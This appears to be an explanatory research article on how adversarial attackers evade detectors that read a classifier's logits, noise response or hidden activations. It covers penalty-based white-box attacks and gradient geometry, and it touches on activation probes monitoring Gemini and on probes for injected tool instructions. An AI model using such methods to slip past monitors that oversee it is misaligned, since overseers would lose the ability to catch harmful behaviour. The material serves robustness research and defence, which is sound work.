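# Evasion of monitors built from a model's own internal or output statistics

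## What is a monitor built from a model's own statistics, and what counts as evading it?

A monitor built from a neural network's own statistics computes a score from numbers the network produces while processing an input, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Those numbers may be the network's final output scores, the change in those scores when someone adds noise to the input, or the values inside its hidden layers. Researchers built early monitors of this kind to catch images that an attacker had altered to fool an image classifier. Related monitors are now used on language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put them into user-facing versions of Gemini.

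Such monitors require little extra computation because the network has already done most of it. But an attacker who can compute the same score can look for inputs that keep it low.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a class, such as "truck". The standard small benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

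The network passes this list through a series of layers. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), a typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. The outputs of the middle layers are the hidden activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 4, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

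Almost every step in this chain is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any number would alter the numbers computed from it. Training uses this to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. An attacker does the same kind of calculation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, each giving the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, computes this list efficiently.

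### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates early known attacks of this kind to 1988 and lists work on spam filters in 2004 as a later instance. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient optimisation is an effective way to find such inputs.

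The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The running example is CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 on each colour value, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, put this at about 3% of the pixel range. A person looking at the altered picture still sees the same truck. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such a limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it makes robustness measurable. They add that a model which fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

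The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, it repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y is its true class, L is the loss, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every colour value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could change a value by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already shown that a single step of the full size could change the answer of GoogLeNet,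 a large image classifier.

The formula pushes the image away from its true class, and any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class and takes gradient steps that lower the loss for that class. Carlini and Wagner's variant has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that reaches its minimum only when the target's logit exceeds all the others by a chosen margin. A larger margin makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

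One defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) later compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the same attack budget. The most robust correctly classified 75.28% of images under a standard set of four attacks and 93.6% of untouched images, compared with 99.5% of untouched images for the best ordinary model. Carlini and Wagner describe how a similar difficulty in classifying attacked images, which was worse at the time, led researchers to try detection. The idea was that a monitor might recognise and reject attacked images even if a classifier could not label them correctly.

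### Scores and thresholds

A monitor computes a score s(x) on input x and flags x when s(x) is greater than a threshold t. The score is also called the detection statistic, and a monitor built to flag adversarial examples given to a classifier is called a detector.

Choosing the threshold t means trading missed attacks against false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. The invented figures below show one monitor at four thresholds, on 100 attacks and 1,000 normal inputs.

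| Threshold t | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Normal inputs flagged (of 1,000) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 200 | 98% | 20% |
| 4 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 6 | 70 | 10 | 70% | 1% |
| 8 | 30 | 1 | 30% | 0.1% |

When attacks are rare, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of a million inputs, the monitor at t = 4 flags 900 attacks and 49,950 harmless inputs, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. This is why operators raise thresholds. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for monitors that look for attempts to misuse Gemini in cyberattacks, they gave false positives the most weight. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, with a 5% false positive rate per check, ten independent checks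 of the same harmless task have a 40.1% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Papers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would use, and can mislead badly. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor used a language model's activations to predict whether the model would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model followed the instruction. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and considers the sample too small to settle how good the monitor is,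 but the gap between the two results is a good reason to ask for the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate.

### What monitors read

The simplest monitors use the model's output scores. A monitor might flag an image when the largest softmax probability is unusually low or the top two logits are unusually close.

Noise-response detectors measure how those scores change across many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Hosseini and colleagues describe a test that measures how much, on average, the noise raises a rival class's logit relative to the predicted class's logit. The test standardises this statistic against normal images and uses thresholds chosen to maximise the true positive rate while keeping the false positive rate near 1%. Feature squeezing is a similar method that compares the outputs on an input with those on a simplified copy, for instance one with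 fewer shades of colour.

Latent-space monitors read the hidden activations. The commonest kind is the activation probe, a small classifier that someone trains on a larger model's activations, using examples with known labels. Kramár and colleagues credit the linear version to Alain and Bengio in 2016. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at any chosen layer it has one list of activations per token. The linear probe multiplies each list by a learned list of weights w, averages over the n tokens, adds a constant b and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

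s(x) = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b )

Here hⱼ is the list of activations at token j and σ is the squashing function. A second language model could instead read every prompt, but this can double the running cost if that model is as capable as the one it monitors. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed comparably well on their tests at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Whoever writes a model's input also influences everything a probe reads from the model's activations. Gao states formally that, for a fixed model, the activations are a function of what the model has read, so they contain no information about the outcome that was absent from the input. A probe is still very useful in practice because it can make the information in the input far easier to extract.

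### What counts as evasion

Evading a monitor takes more than a low score. An untouched photograph of a truck has a low score too, and so does an altered one that the classifier still gets right. For a detector on an image classifier, an altered image x′ made from an original x counts as evasion when it meets two conditions at once, inside the budget:

- the classifier gives x′ a wrong class (or, in a targeted attack, the class the attacker chose);
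- the score s(x′) stays at or below t.

Published results often report the two conditions separately, so a reader has to combine them. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, tune their attacks until more than 99% of the images fool the classifier, and report the detector's true positive rate on those images. A low rate therefore means evasion, but it would mean little if half the images had failed to fool the classifier.

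Whether an image evades the monitor also depends on the threshold. An image that goes undetected at a false positive rate of 1% may be caught at 5%, because the lower threshold flags more images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, observed that a defender can defeat a barely successful attack by slightly adjusting the threshold, so they had their attacker push the score as low as the distance limit permits.

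For a language model, the first condition is that the model does something its operator meant to prevent. The budget is harder to apply, because text comes in discrete pieces and has no obvious counterpart to changing a colour value by 8. NIST adds that an altered text has to keep its meaning.

### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can meet both conditions depends heavily on what that attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

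- A *zero-knowledge* attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a monitor exists.
- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows what type of monitor is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor the exact training data. This attacker can build a substitute from similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the result transfers.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the model, the monitor and all their parameters. Most of the literature names this the white-box setting.

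An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is an adaptive attack.

Security researchers judge a defence by how well it withstands an attacker who knows how it works, a practice that comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning, where they allow a defence to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise on every input meets both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows what an output would have been without the vector can subtract that from the actual output to recover it.

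They see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even then, and later regretted not making this explicit. Testing against an adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, though the designers had tested nearly all of them this way.

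A white-box test assumes a fully informed attacker, and few real attackers are. Outsiders do not normally have the weights of Gemini or of its probes, and NIST describes black-box attacks, made with little or no inside knowledge, as the most practical kind. The white-box test is still useful because a monitor that withstands every fully informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones, whereas withstanding less informed attackers doesn't show that it would withstand fully informed ones. A white-box failure shows that evasive inputs exist and that someone with full access can find them. Separate evidence is needed to show how hard they are to find from outside and how often attacks will succeed in the field.

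The claim at issue, which primarily concerns fully informed attackers, is that they can add a detection signal computed by a differentiable model to the objective they are optimising and produce inputs that mimic normal ones. The word "mimicry" comes from network security, where it meant disguising malicious packets as ordinary traffic. Biggio and colleagues borrowed it for an extra term in their attacker's objective that rewards resemblance to legitimate samples. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors by writing new loss functions for them. Hosseini and colleagues went further and concluded from experiments with one network on CIFAR-10 that new adversarial examples can always evade "both the network and any detector".

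## Why do ordinary adversarial examples give themselves away under noise?

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) described the detector that Hosseini and colleagues attacked. On one CIFAR-10 network, it flagged 99.1% of images altered by ordinary attacks and 0.2% of normal ones. It works because a little random noise barely changes a network's scores for a normal photograph but partly undoes the effect of an attack.

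### From log-odds to a flag

Adding noise to an input before classifying it is a well-known defence, meant to drown out the attacker's change so that the model assigns the input its true class. Roth and colleagues note that unstructured noise rarely achieves this without losing too much accuracy. They instead add noise to see which way the scores move.

Let f(x, z) be the logit that the network gives class z on input x, and let y be the class it predicts for x without noise. The log-odds between the two classes are the difference between their logits:

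o(x, z) = f(x, z) − f(x, y)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities. It is negative for every class other than y, because y has the largest logit. The test then adds random noise η to the input many times and averages the change:

g(x, z) = average over η of [ o(x + η, z) − o(x, z) ]

On a normal image g is usually small and slightly positive, since noise makes the network a little less certain. Its usual size depends on the two classes. Noise might push a cat's scores towards "dog" more than towards "truck", for example. Roth and colleagues therefore calculate, for each pair of classes, the mean m and standard deviation d of this change on normal training images, and standardise:

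s(x, z) = ( g(x, z) − m ) / d

Each pair also has its own threshold τ, which makes 90 thresholds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The test flags x if s(x, z) reaches τ for at least one class z. Roth and colleagues used held-out normal and attacked images to set the thresholds so that the false positive rate stayed under 1%.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the network classifies it as a ship. In the invented figures below, each pair of classes has a normal mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.

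| Class | Logit without noise | Average logit with noise | Log-odds without noise | Average log-odds with noise | Rise | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship (predicted) | 12 | 9 | – | – | – | – |
| Truck (true) | 7 | 8 | −5 | −1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Frog | 1 | 1 | −11 | −8 | 3 | 2.5 |

The log-odds for "truck" rise by 4, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the normal mean, so the test flags the image. "Ship" still has the largest average logit under noise, so noise alone would not have corrected the label. Roth and colleagues saw this in real images too. As they added noise to an attacked image, the probability of the true class grew faster than that of its strongest rival but never became the largest.

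The standardised scores can also correct the label. "Truck" exceeds its threshold by 1.5 and "frog" by only 0.5, so the simplest correction relabels the image as a truck. Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small logistic-regression classifier for each predicted class, with all nine standardised scores as input.

Their full version draws noise of several kinds and strengths, takes 256 samples of each, and flags an image if most kinds of noise indicate an attack. Using a single well-chosen kind with fewer samples worked nearly as well and was about ten times faster. Detection depends a good deal on the strength of the noise. When Hosseini and colleagues re-ran the test at a 1% false positive rate, it flagged over 96% of ordinary attacks with strong enough noise, but only 38.2% with very weak noise.

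### The adversarial cone

Roth and colleagues conjecture that standard attacks overfit, much as a model does when it learns details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. An attack is optimized on a single image, and each gradient step tunes the change to that image's exact pixels. The usual loss doesn't reward a change that would still work if the pixels were slightly different.

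The noise test exposes this because the order of addition makes no difference. If x* is the original photograph and Δ is the attacker's change, then

(x* + Δ) + η = (x* + η) + Δ

The left side is the attacked image with noise added, which the test feeds to the network. The right side is a noisy photograph of the truck plus the change that the attacker designed for the clean photograph. If that change works less well on the noisy photograph, the scores drift back towards "truck".

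Roth and colleagues took many flat slices through the space of possible images and plotted the probability of the true class, averaged over the slices. One axis of each slice ran from the original image through the attacked one and beyond, and the other ran in a random direction at right angles to it. The attacked image lay inside a narrow, cone-like region where that probability was low, with the true class on both sides. They called this region the adversarial cone. Random noise moves an image mostly at right angles to the first axis, because in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the part of a random step that lies along any one chosen direction is typically about 2% of the step's length.

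Two of their measurements make the account more plausible. At a budget of 8/255, an attacked CIFAR-10 image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the dataset, so the original class is the one we would expect to reappear when noise weakens the attack. Attacked images were also, on average, a little farther than normal images from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes (0.37 against 0.27 in Euclidean distance). Being close to a boundary is therefore probably not why noise changes their predicted class.

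Tramèr and colleagues tie the detector's success more directly to what particular attacks optimise. PGD keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed into the wrong class, which makes the network abnormally confident in that class and leaves a high score that noise can sharply reduce. In the example above, the fall in the "ship" logit accounts for three of the four points. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stop just past the boundary, where noise easily reverses the decision. Both kinds of attack are detectable because of where they stop, which an attacker can change.

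### How well the noise test did

Roth and colleagues tested the detector on three CIFAR-10 networks and on five networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, varying the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 barely changed the detection rate.

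| Dataset | Network | Attacked images flagged | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 99.6% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

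With its labels corrected, the Wide ResNet classified 96.0% of normal images and 92.7% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 96.2% and 2.6% without the correction. An adversarially trained network of the same design got 87.3% and 55.2% right. The new method seemed to offer far more protection with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images, and it needed no retraining.

Mądry and colleagues' own 20-step attack had reduced such a network to 45.8% accuracy at the same budget, compared with 55.2% here. This suggests that Roth and colleagues' version of PGD was somewhat weaker than it could have been.

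Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and computed each PGD step on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise from the same source as the detector's, so that the wrong answer would persist under noise. Detection fell to 71.4% on the Wide ResNet, 75.5% on the 7-layer network and 81.3% on the 4-layer network. They had loosened the thresholds for this test, and false positives rose to between 2.8% and 4.5%, so performance fell by more than the detection rates alone suggest. The correction got worse by a larger margin, and only about 56% of attacked images ended up with the right label on all three networks.

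Roth and colleagues reported that their detector missed between 19% and 29% of the attacked images, which is too many to support their conclusion that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". Still, it compared well with earlier detectors. The one that held up best in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which was based on dropout uncertainty, caught only 2% of their attacks.

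The defence-aware attack was also weak because it rewarded wrong answers that held up under noise, but not a normal level of confidence. The detector measures how far the log-odds move from their starting point, so an attack that pushes the starting point to an extreme can be detected even when the noisy copies are also misclassified. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the attacker optimised the wrong quantity. Roth and colleagues did try computing gradients through the test itself, but this worked less well than averaging over noise.

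### Feature squeezing

A detector can also disturb an image by removing detail instead of adding random noise. Each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 256 possible levels, many more than are needed to recognise the object in it. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that this unnecessary detail gives attackers much of their freedom to construct adversarial examples. Their detector removes some of it and checks whether the prediction changes. It relies on attacks depending on detail that the correct classification doesn't need.

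Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification, which they call squeezers:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With four bits there are 16 levels, 17 apart, so every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. An attacker's change from 120 to 126 vanishes, but a change from 120 to 128 crosses into the next level and grows.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. It is good at removing isolated extreme pixels, which some attacks produce.
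- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

The detector compares the softmax probabilities for the original image with those for each squeezed copy. It adds up the absolute differences over all classes, which gives a score between 0 and 2, and keeps the largest score from any squeezer. Suppose the network assigns an image 90% for "ship" and 10% for "truck", and its smoothed copy 30% and 70%. The score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, just above the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. They set thresholds using only normal images, so that at most 5% of the training images exceeded them. This meant they didn't need to know which attack to expect.

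| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful attacks flagged | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1-bit colour, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, median, non-local | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Squeezing works unusually well on digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding to two levels barely affects a normal image. The detection threshold for MNIST was only 0.0029. On colour photographs, squeezing also changes predictions on normal images, so the threshold has to be far higher and more attacks go undetected.

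The overall rates also depend on the mixture of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini and Wagner's method, and the detector flagged at least 98% of images from each. It flagged only 20.8% of images from the single-step gradient attack and 55.0% from its repeated version, which is very close to PGD. Xu and colleagues suspected that these cruder attacks make larger changes, which their squeezers don't fully remove. They had 100 starting images per attack and measured detection on a random half of the resulting examples, so each percentage comes from roughly 50 images.

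Xu and colleagues were more careful than Roth and colleagues about attackers who know the defence, and wrote that feature squeezing is "not immune" to them. On MNIST they tried an attack that penalises any difference between the predictions on the original and squeezed images. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change the pixels without limit. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 of the pixel range, a common budget for MNIST, the success rate dropped to 1%. Clipping a finished attack favours the defence, however, because an attacker who knows the budget would search within it from the start.

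### Stable under noise and close to a boundary

Roth's and Xu's detectors both flag predictions that change too easily. An attacker could respond by moving the image deeper into the wrong class's region, where small disturbances no longer change the prediction. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that a noise test alone cannot stop an informed attacker, and added a second test meant to catch this response.

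Theoretical work on high-dimensional spaces suggests that almost every natural image lies close to a boundary with any other class, which is why gradient attacks succeed with such small changes. Random noise hardly ever reaches those boundaries, because few directions lead to them. A normal image is therefore stable under random noise but unstable under a deliberate attack. Building on this, Yu and colleagues proposed that an adversarial example can't easily have both properties at once.

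Their detector makes three measurements on each incoming image:

1. It adds Gaussian noise and measures the total change in the softmax probabilities.
2. It runs a gradient attack on the image, aimed at a chosen class, and counts the steps until the prediction becomes that class.
3. It counts the steps of a gradient attack that only has to change the prediction to something else.

The detector rejects the image if any of the three numbers is too large. A high step count means that the image lies suspiciously far from a boundary. The defender in effect attacks every incoming image, and treats success in few steps as a sign that nobody has already attacked it.

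Yu and colleagues tested the supposed conflict on 1,000 ImageNet images. An ordinary attack left images close to a decision boundary, where the number of steps needed to reach another class was normal but the response to noise was abnormal. When they added the noise response to the attacker's objective, it fell into the normal range after about 100 gradient steps. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach another class began to rise above normal.

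They then built an attack against all three measurements, with a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, which is over three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and often visibly distorts the picture. Changing the attack's learning rate, which controls the size of each step, changed which test flagged more images. At a false positive rate of 20% for each test, the noise test flagged 58.5% of images from a slow PGD attack and the targeted step count flagged 20.5%. For a fast attack, the figures were 6.6% and 72.4%.

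In its worst results on ImageNet, the full detector caught 49% of attacked images with ResNet-101 and 46.8% with Inception V3, at a false positive rate of 20%. Feature squeezing caught almost none under a comparable attack. Against attackers with a budget of 0.03 who knew the classifier but not the detector, the full detector caught about 98% at a false positive rate of 5%.

The detector performs poorly against an informed attacker, because it can miss about half of the attacks while rejecting one normal image in five. With false positives cut to 10%, its worst detection rate fell to 26.4% on ResNet-101 and 19.9% on Inception V3. It was also slow, taking around five seconds for a normal ImageNet picture. Yu and colleagues acknowledged both problems and did not claim that the method was impervious. They claimed that the attacker faces a real trade-off, but the evidence for this is weaker than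 it looks. An optimiser may fail to satisfy several demands together because the demands truly conflict or because it is badly suited to the job.

CIFAR-10 poses a harder problem for the theory. Yu and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet network. They also expected its normal images to lie relatively farther from boundaries, because small images have fewer dimensions. Since both assumptions fail there, they advised against using the detector in such settings. A property that disappears with a different dataset and network can hardly be inherent to adversarial examples.

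### Whether the weakness belongs to the image or the attack

Researchers observed fragility under noise, dependence on fine detail and an unusual distance from a boundary in images produced by a handful of attack programs. The definition of an adversarial example requires none of these traits. Each program selects one image, for its high loss or small change, from the enormous number within the allowed perturbation, so the traits its images share may come from how it selects them.

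Tramèr and colleagues, who later reduced both noise-based tests' detection rates to zero on CIFAR-10, call it a "common misconception" that the peculiarities of standard attacks can expose all adversarial examples. Hosseini and colleagues regard sensitivity to noise as a subtle property of the examples people had tested, not a fundamental one. High detection rates on standard attacks still indicate how well a detector works against attackers who don't know it exists or don't bother to adapt to it.

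Researchers continue to propose detectors of this kind. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, slide a mask across CIFAR-10 images and measure how much the network's confidence fluctuates. Across nine standard attacks and more than 1,800 test images, confidence fluctuated significantly more on adversarial examples than on the originals, which they present as a step towards understanding "intrinsic differences" between the two. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a detector for radiological images that adds Gaussian noise of a few percent and compares the predictions before and after. As in Roth and colleagues' work, the noise moves predictions on attacked images back towards the original class.

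## Why can a monitor's score be added to what the attacker optimises?

The argument that a fully informed attacker can keep a monitor's score low while fooling the classifier rests on two premises: the score has a gradient that shows how to change the pixels to lower it, and an evasive image exists within the budget. If no such image exists, the monitor is safe from any search, but if only the gradient is missing, it is safe just until someone finds a better way to search.

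### From a constraint to a penalty

Let ℓ(x′) be the task loss, which is low when the classifier gives the altered image x′ the wrong class that the attacker wants. With d for distance and ε for the budget, the attacker's problem is:

minimise ℓ(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and s(x′) ≤ t

PGD enforces the budget by clipping each colour value. There is no such shortcut for the score, because it depends on all 3,072 colour values at once in a complicated way. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that ordinary gradient descent cannot handle a constraint of this kind directly. Attackers usually replace it with a penalty:

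minimise ℓ(x′) + λ · max( s(x′) − t, 0 ) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much evading the monitor counts relative to fooling the classifier. With a threshold of 4 and λ = 0.5, a score of 7 adds 1.5 to the total. A score of 3 is below the threshold and adds nothing, so the attacker can use the rest of the budget to fool the classifier.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, used a similar weighted sum to attack their own detector. They had trained a small network to recognise attacked CIFAR-10 images from a classifier's intermediate activations. On an even mix of normal and attacked images, it was right over 90% of the time for attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Their new attack weighted the classifier's loss by 1 − σ and the detector's loss by σ. At σ = 1 the attack can succeed by leaving the image unchanged,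 so they counted only images that the classifier got wrong. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector did little better than guessing while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. The attack changed each colour value by at most 1 out of 255.

### How the gradient reaches the pixels

A monitor built from a network's own numbers computes its score in two stages. The network turns the image x into activations or logits h₁, h₂ and so on, and the monitor turns those into a score s. By the chain rule, the effect of colour value xᵢ on the score is

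∂s/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂s/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ)

The second factor describes how the network's activations respond to the pixels. Attacking the classifier requires the same kind of derivatives, which backpropagation computes. The first factor depends only on the monitor and is often very simple. For a linear probe without its final squashing function, it is the learned weight on that activation. The gradient takes little compute for the same reason that running the monitor does.

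Gradients can still be useless in practice. Biggio and colleagues derived the gradient for a network with one hidden layer and a sigmoid output g, which lies between 0 and 1. Every entry of the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999, so the gradient offers an attacker very little guidance when the network is very confident.

Biggio and colleagues saw this effect when they attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and the false positive rate was 0.5%. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but only because the search stalled in flat regions after a few steps. Adding a mimicry term, which rewards resemblance to legitimate files, gave the search a slope to follow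 again. An attacker with full access can often do something even simpler and optimise the number that goes into the squashing function. That number ranks inputs in the same order as the function's output and doesn't flatten out.

### An informative gradient and an evasive image

A differentiable monitor always has a gradient, but that gradient may not be informative. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner, shows how much this matters on an MNIST network with no monitor. It compares seven ways of writing the attacker's goal, including one that uses the softmax probability of the target class and one that uses the gap between logits. With the hardest target class for each image, the probability version succeeded on 24% to 35% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values valid, while the logit version succeeded on all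 of them.

The logit version found adversarial images in every case, so they existed even where the probability version failed. The probability version failed because its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial one. A weight large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the adversarial image. A monitor tested only with the probability version would have seemed stronger than it was.

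Differentiability doesn't determine whether an evasive image exists. A monitor could contain a second classifier that is never wrong within the budget, and flag any image on which the two classifiers disagree. Even if both networks were differentiable and their gradients perfectly informative, the monitor would flag every image that fooled the first classifier. Following the monitor's gradient would only move the image back towards the correct class.

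Such a monitor is secure because its signal is tied to the error itself, though building one may be no easier than building a classifier that attackers cannot fool. Biggio and colleagues mention a more practical case, in which a malicious PDF must contain a working exploit, so the attacker may be unable to make it resemble a legitimate file in every respect. By contrast, a misclassified image need not be sensitive to noise.

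Most monitors fall somewhere between these cases. Metzen and colleagues observe that the images that fool both the classifier and a fixed detector are a subset, probably a small one, of those that fool the classifier. Adding a monitor therefore never gives the attacker more options, and how many it removes depends on how closely the monitor's signal is related to what the attacker has to change.

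### A linear illustration

Suppose adding a change δ to an image alters the classifier's score by w·δ and the monitor's score by v·δ, where w and v are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. The attacker must raise the classifier's score by a fixed amount a. Without a monitor, the smallest change that does this has length a and points along w.

Now suppose the monitor's score must stay the same. The attacker has to remove the part of w that lies along v, which leaves the direction

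w − (cos θ) v

This vector has length sin θ. Moving one unit in its direction raises the classifier's score by only sin θ, so the attacker has to move a / sin θ instead of a.

Suppose there are two pixels, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0.87, 0.5), which are 30 degrees apart. Without the monitor, the attacker changes the first pixel by 1. With the monitor, the attacker also has to change the second pixel by −1.73 to cancel the effect on the monitor's score. The total change has length 2, twice what it was without the monitor.

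| Angle between classifier and monitor | Size of change needed, relative to no monitor |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 |
| 80° | 1.015 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 45° | 1.41 |
| 30° | 2.00 |
| 10° | 5.76 |
| 0° | impossible |

A monitor that reads a random direction would barely hinder this attacker. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so the attacker can avoid the monitor with a change to the image only around 0.02% larger. Training a detector on attacked images instead pulls v towards the directions that attackers use, which makes θ smaller. But normal images also vary along w, because the classifier uses that direction to tell ships from trucks, so a monitor almost parallel to w would flag many ordinary ships.

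The extra change needed to evade the monitor stops the attacker only if it exceeds their spare budget. If the budget is five times the smallest change that fools the classifier, the attacker can evade both at any angle above about 11.5 degrees. If the budget is only 10% larger than that smallest change, the angle has to be above about 65 degrees. The same monitor should therefore add more protection to a classifier that is already hard to fool.

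### What the illustration leaves out

The attacker only has to keep the monitor's score at or below the threshold, which is easier than keeping it the same. In the two-pixel example, the unmonitored attack raises the monitor's score by 0.87. If the original image's score is 0.5 below the threshold, the attacker needs a change of only 1.24, compared with 2 to keep the score the same. Even at an angle of zero, an attacker can succeed if the original score is far enough below the threshold.

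A monitor can also read many directions at once. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that if the attacker can use only m randomly chosen dimensions out of d, the smallest successful change grows by a factor of about √(d/m). A monitor that blocked 1,000 random directions in a CIFAR-10 image would make that change about 22% larger, and blocking 99% of all directions would make it about ten times as large. The theorem holds exactly for linear classifiers, and approximately for others if their decision boundaries don't curve too much. Experiments on several image networks agreed well with it.

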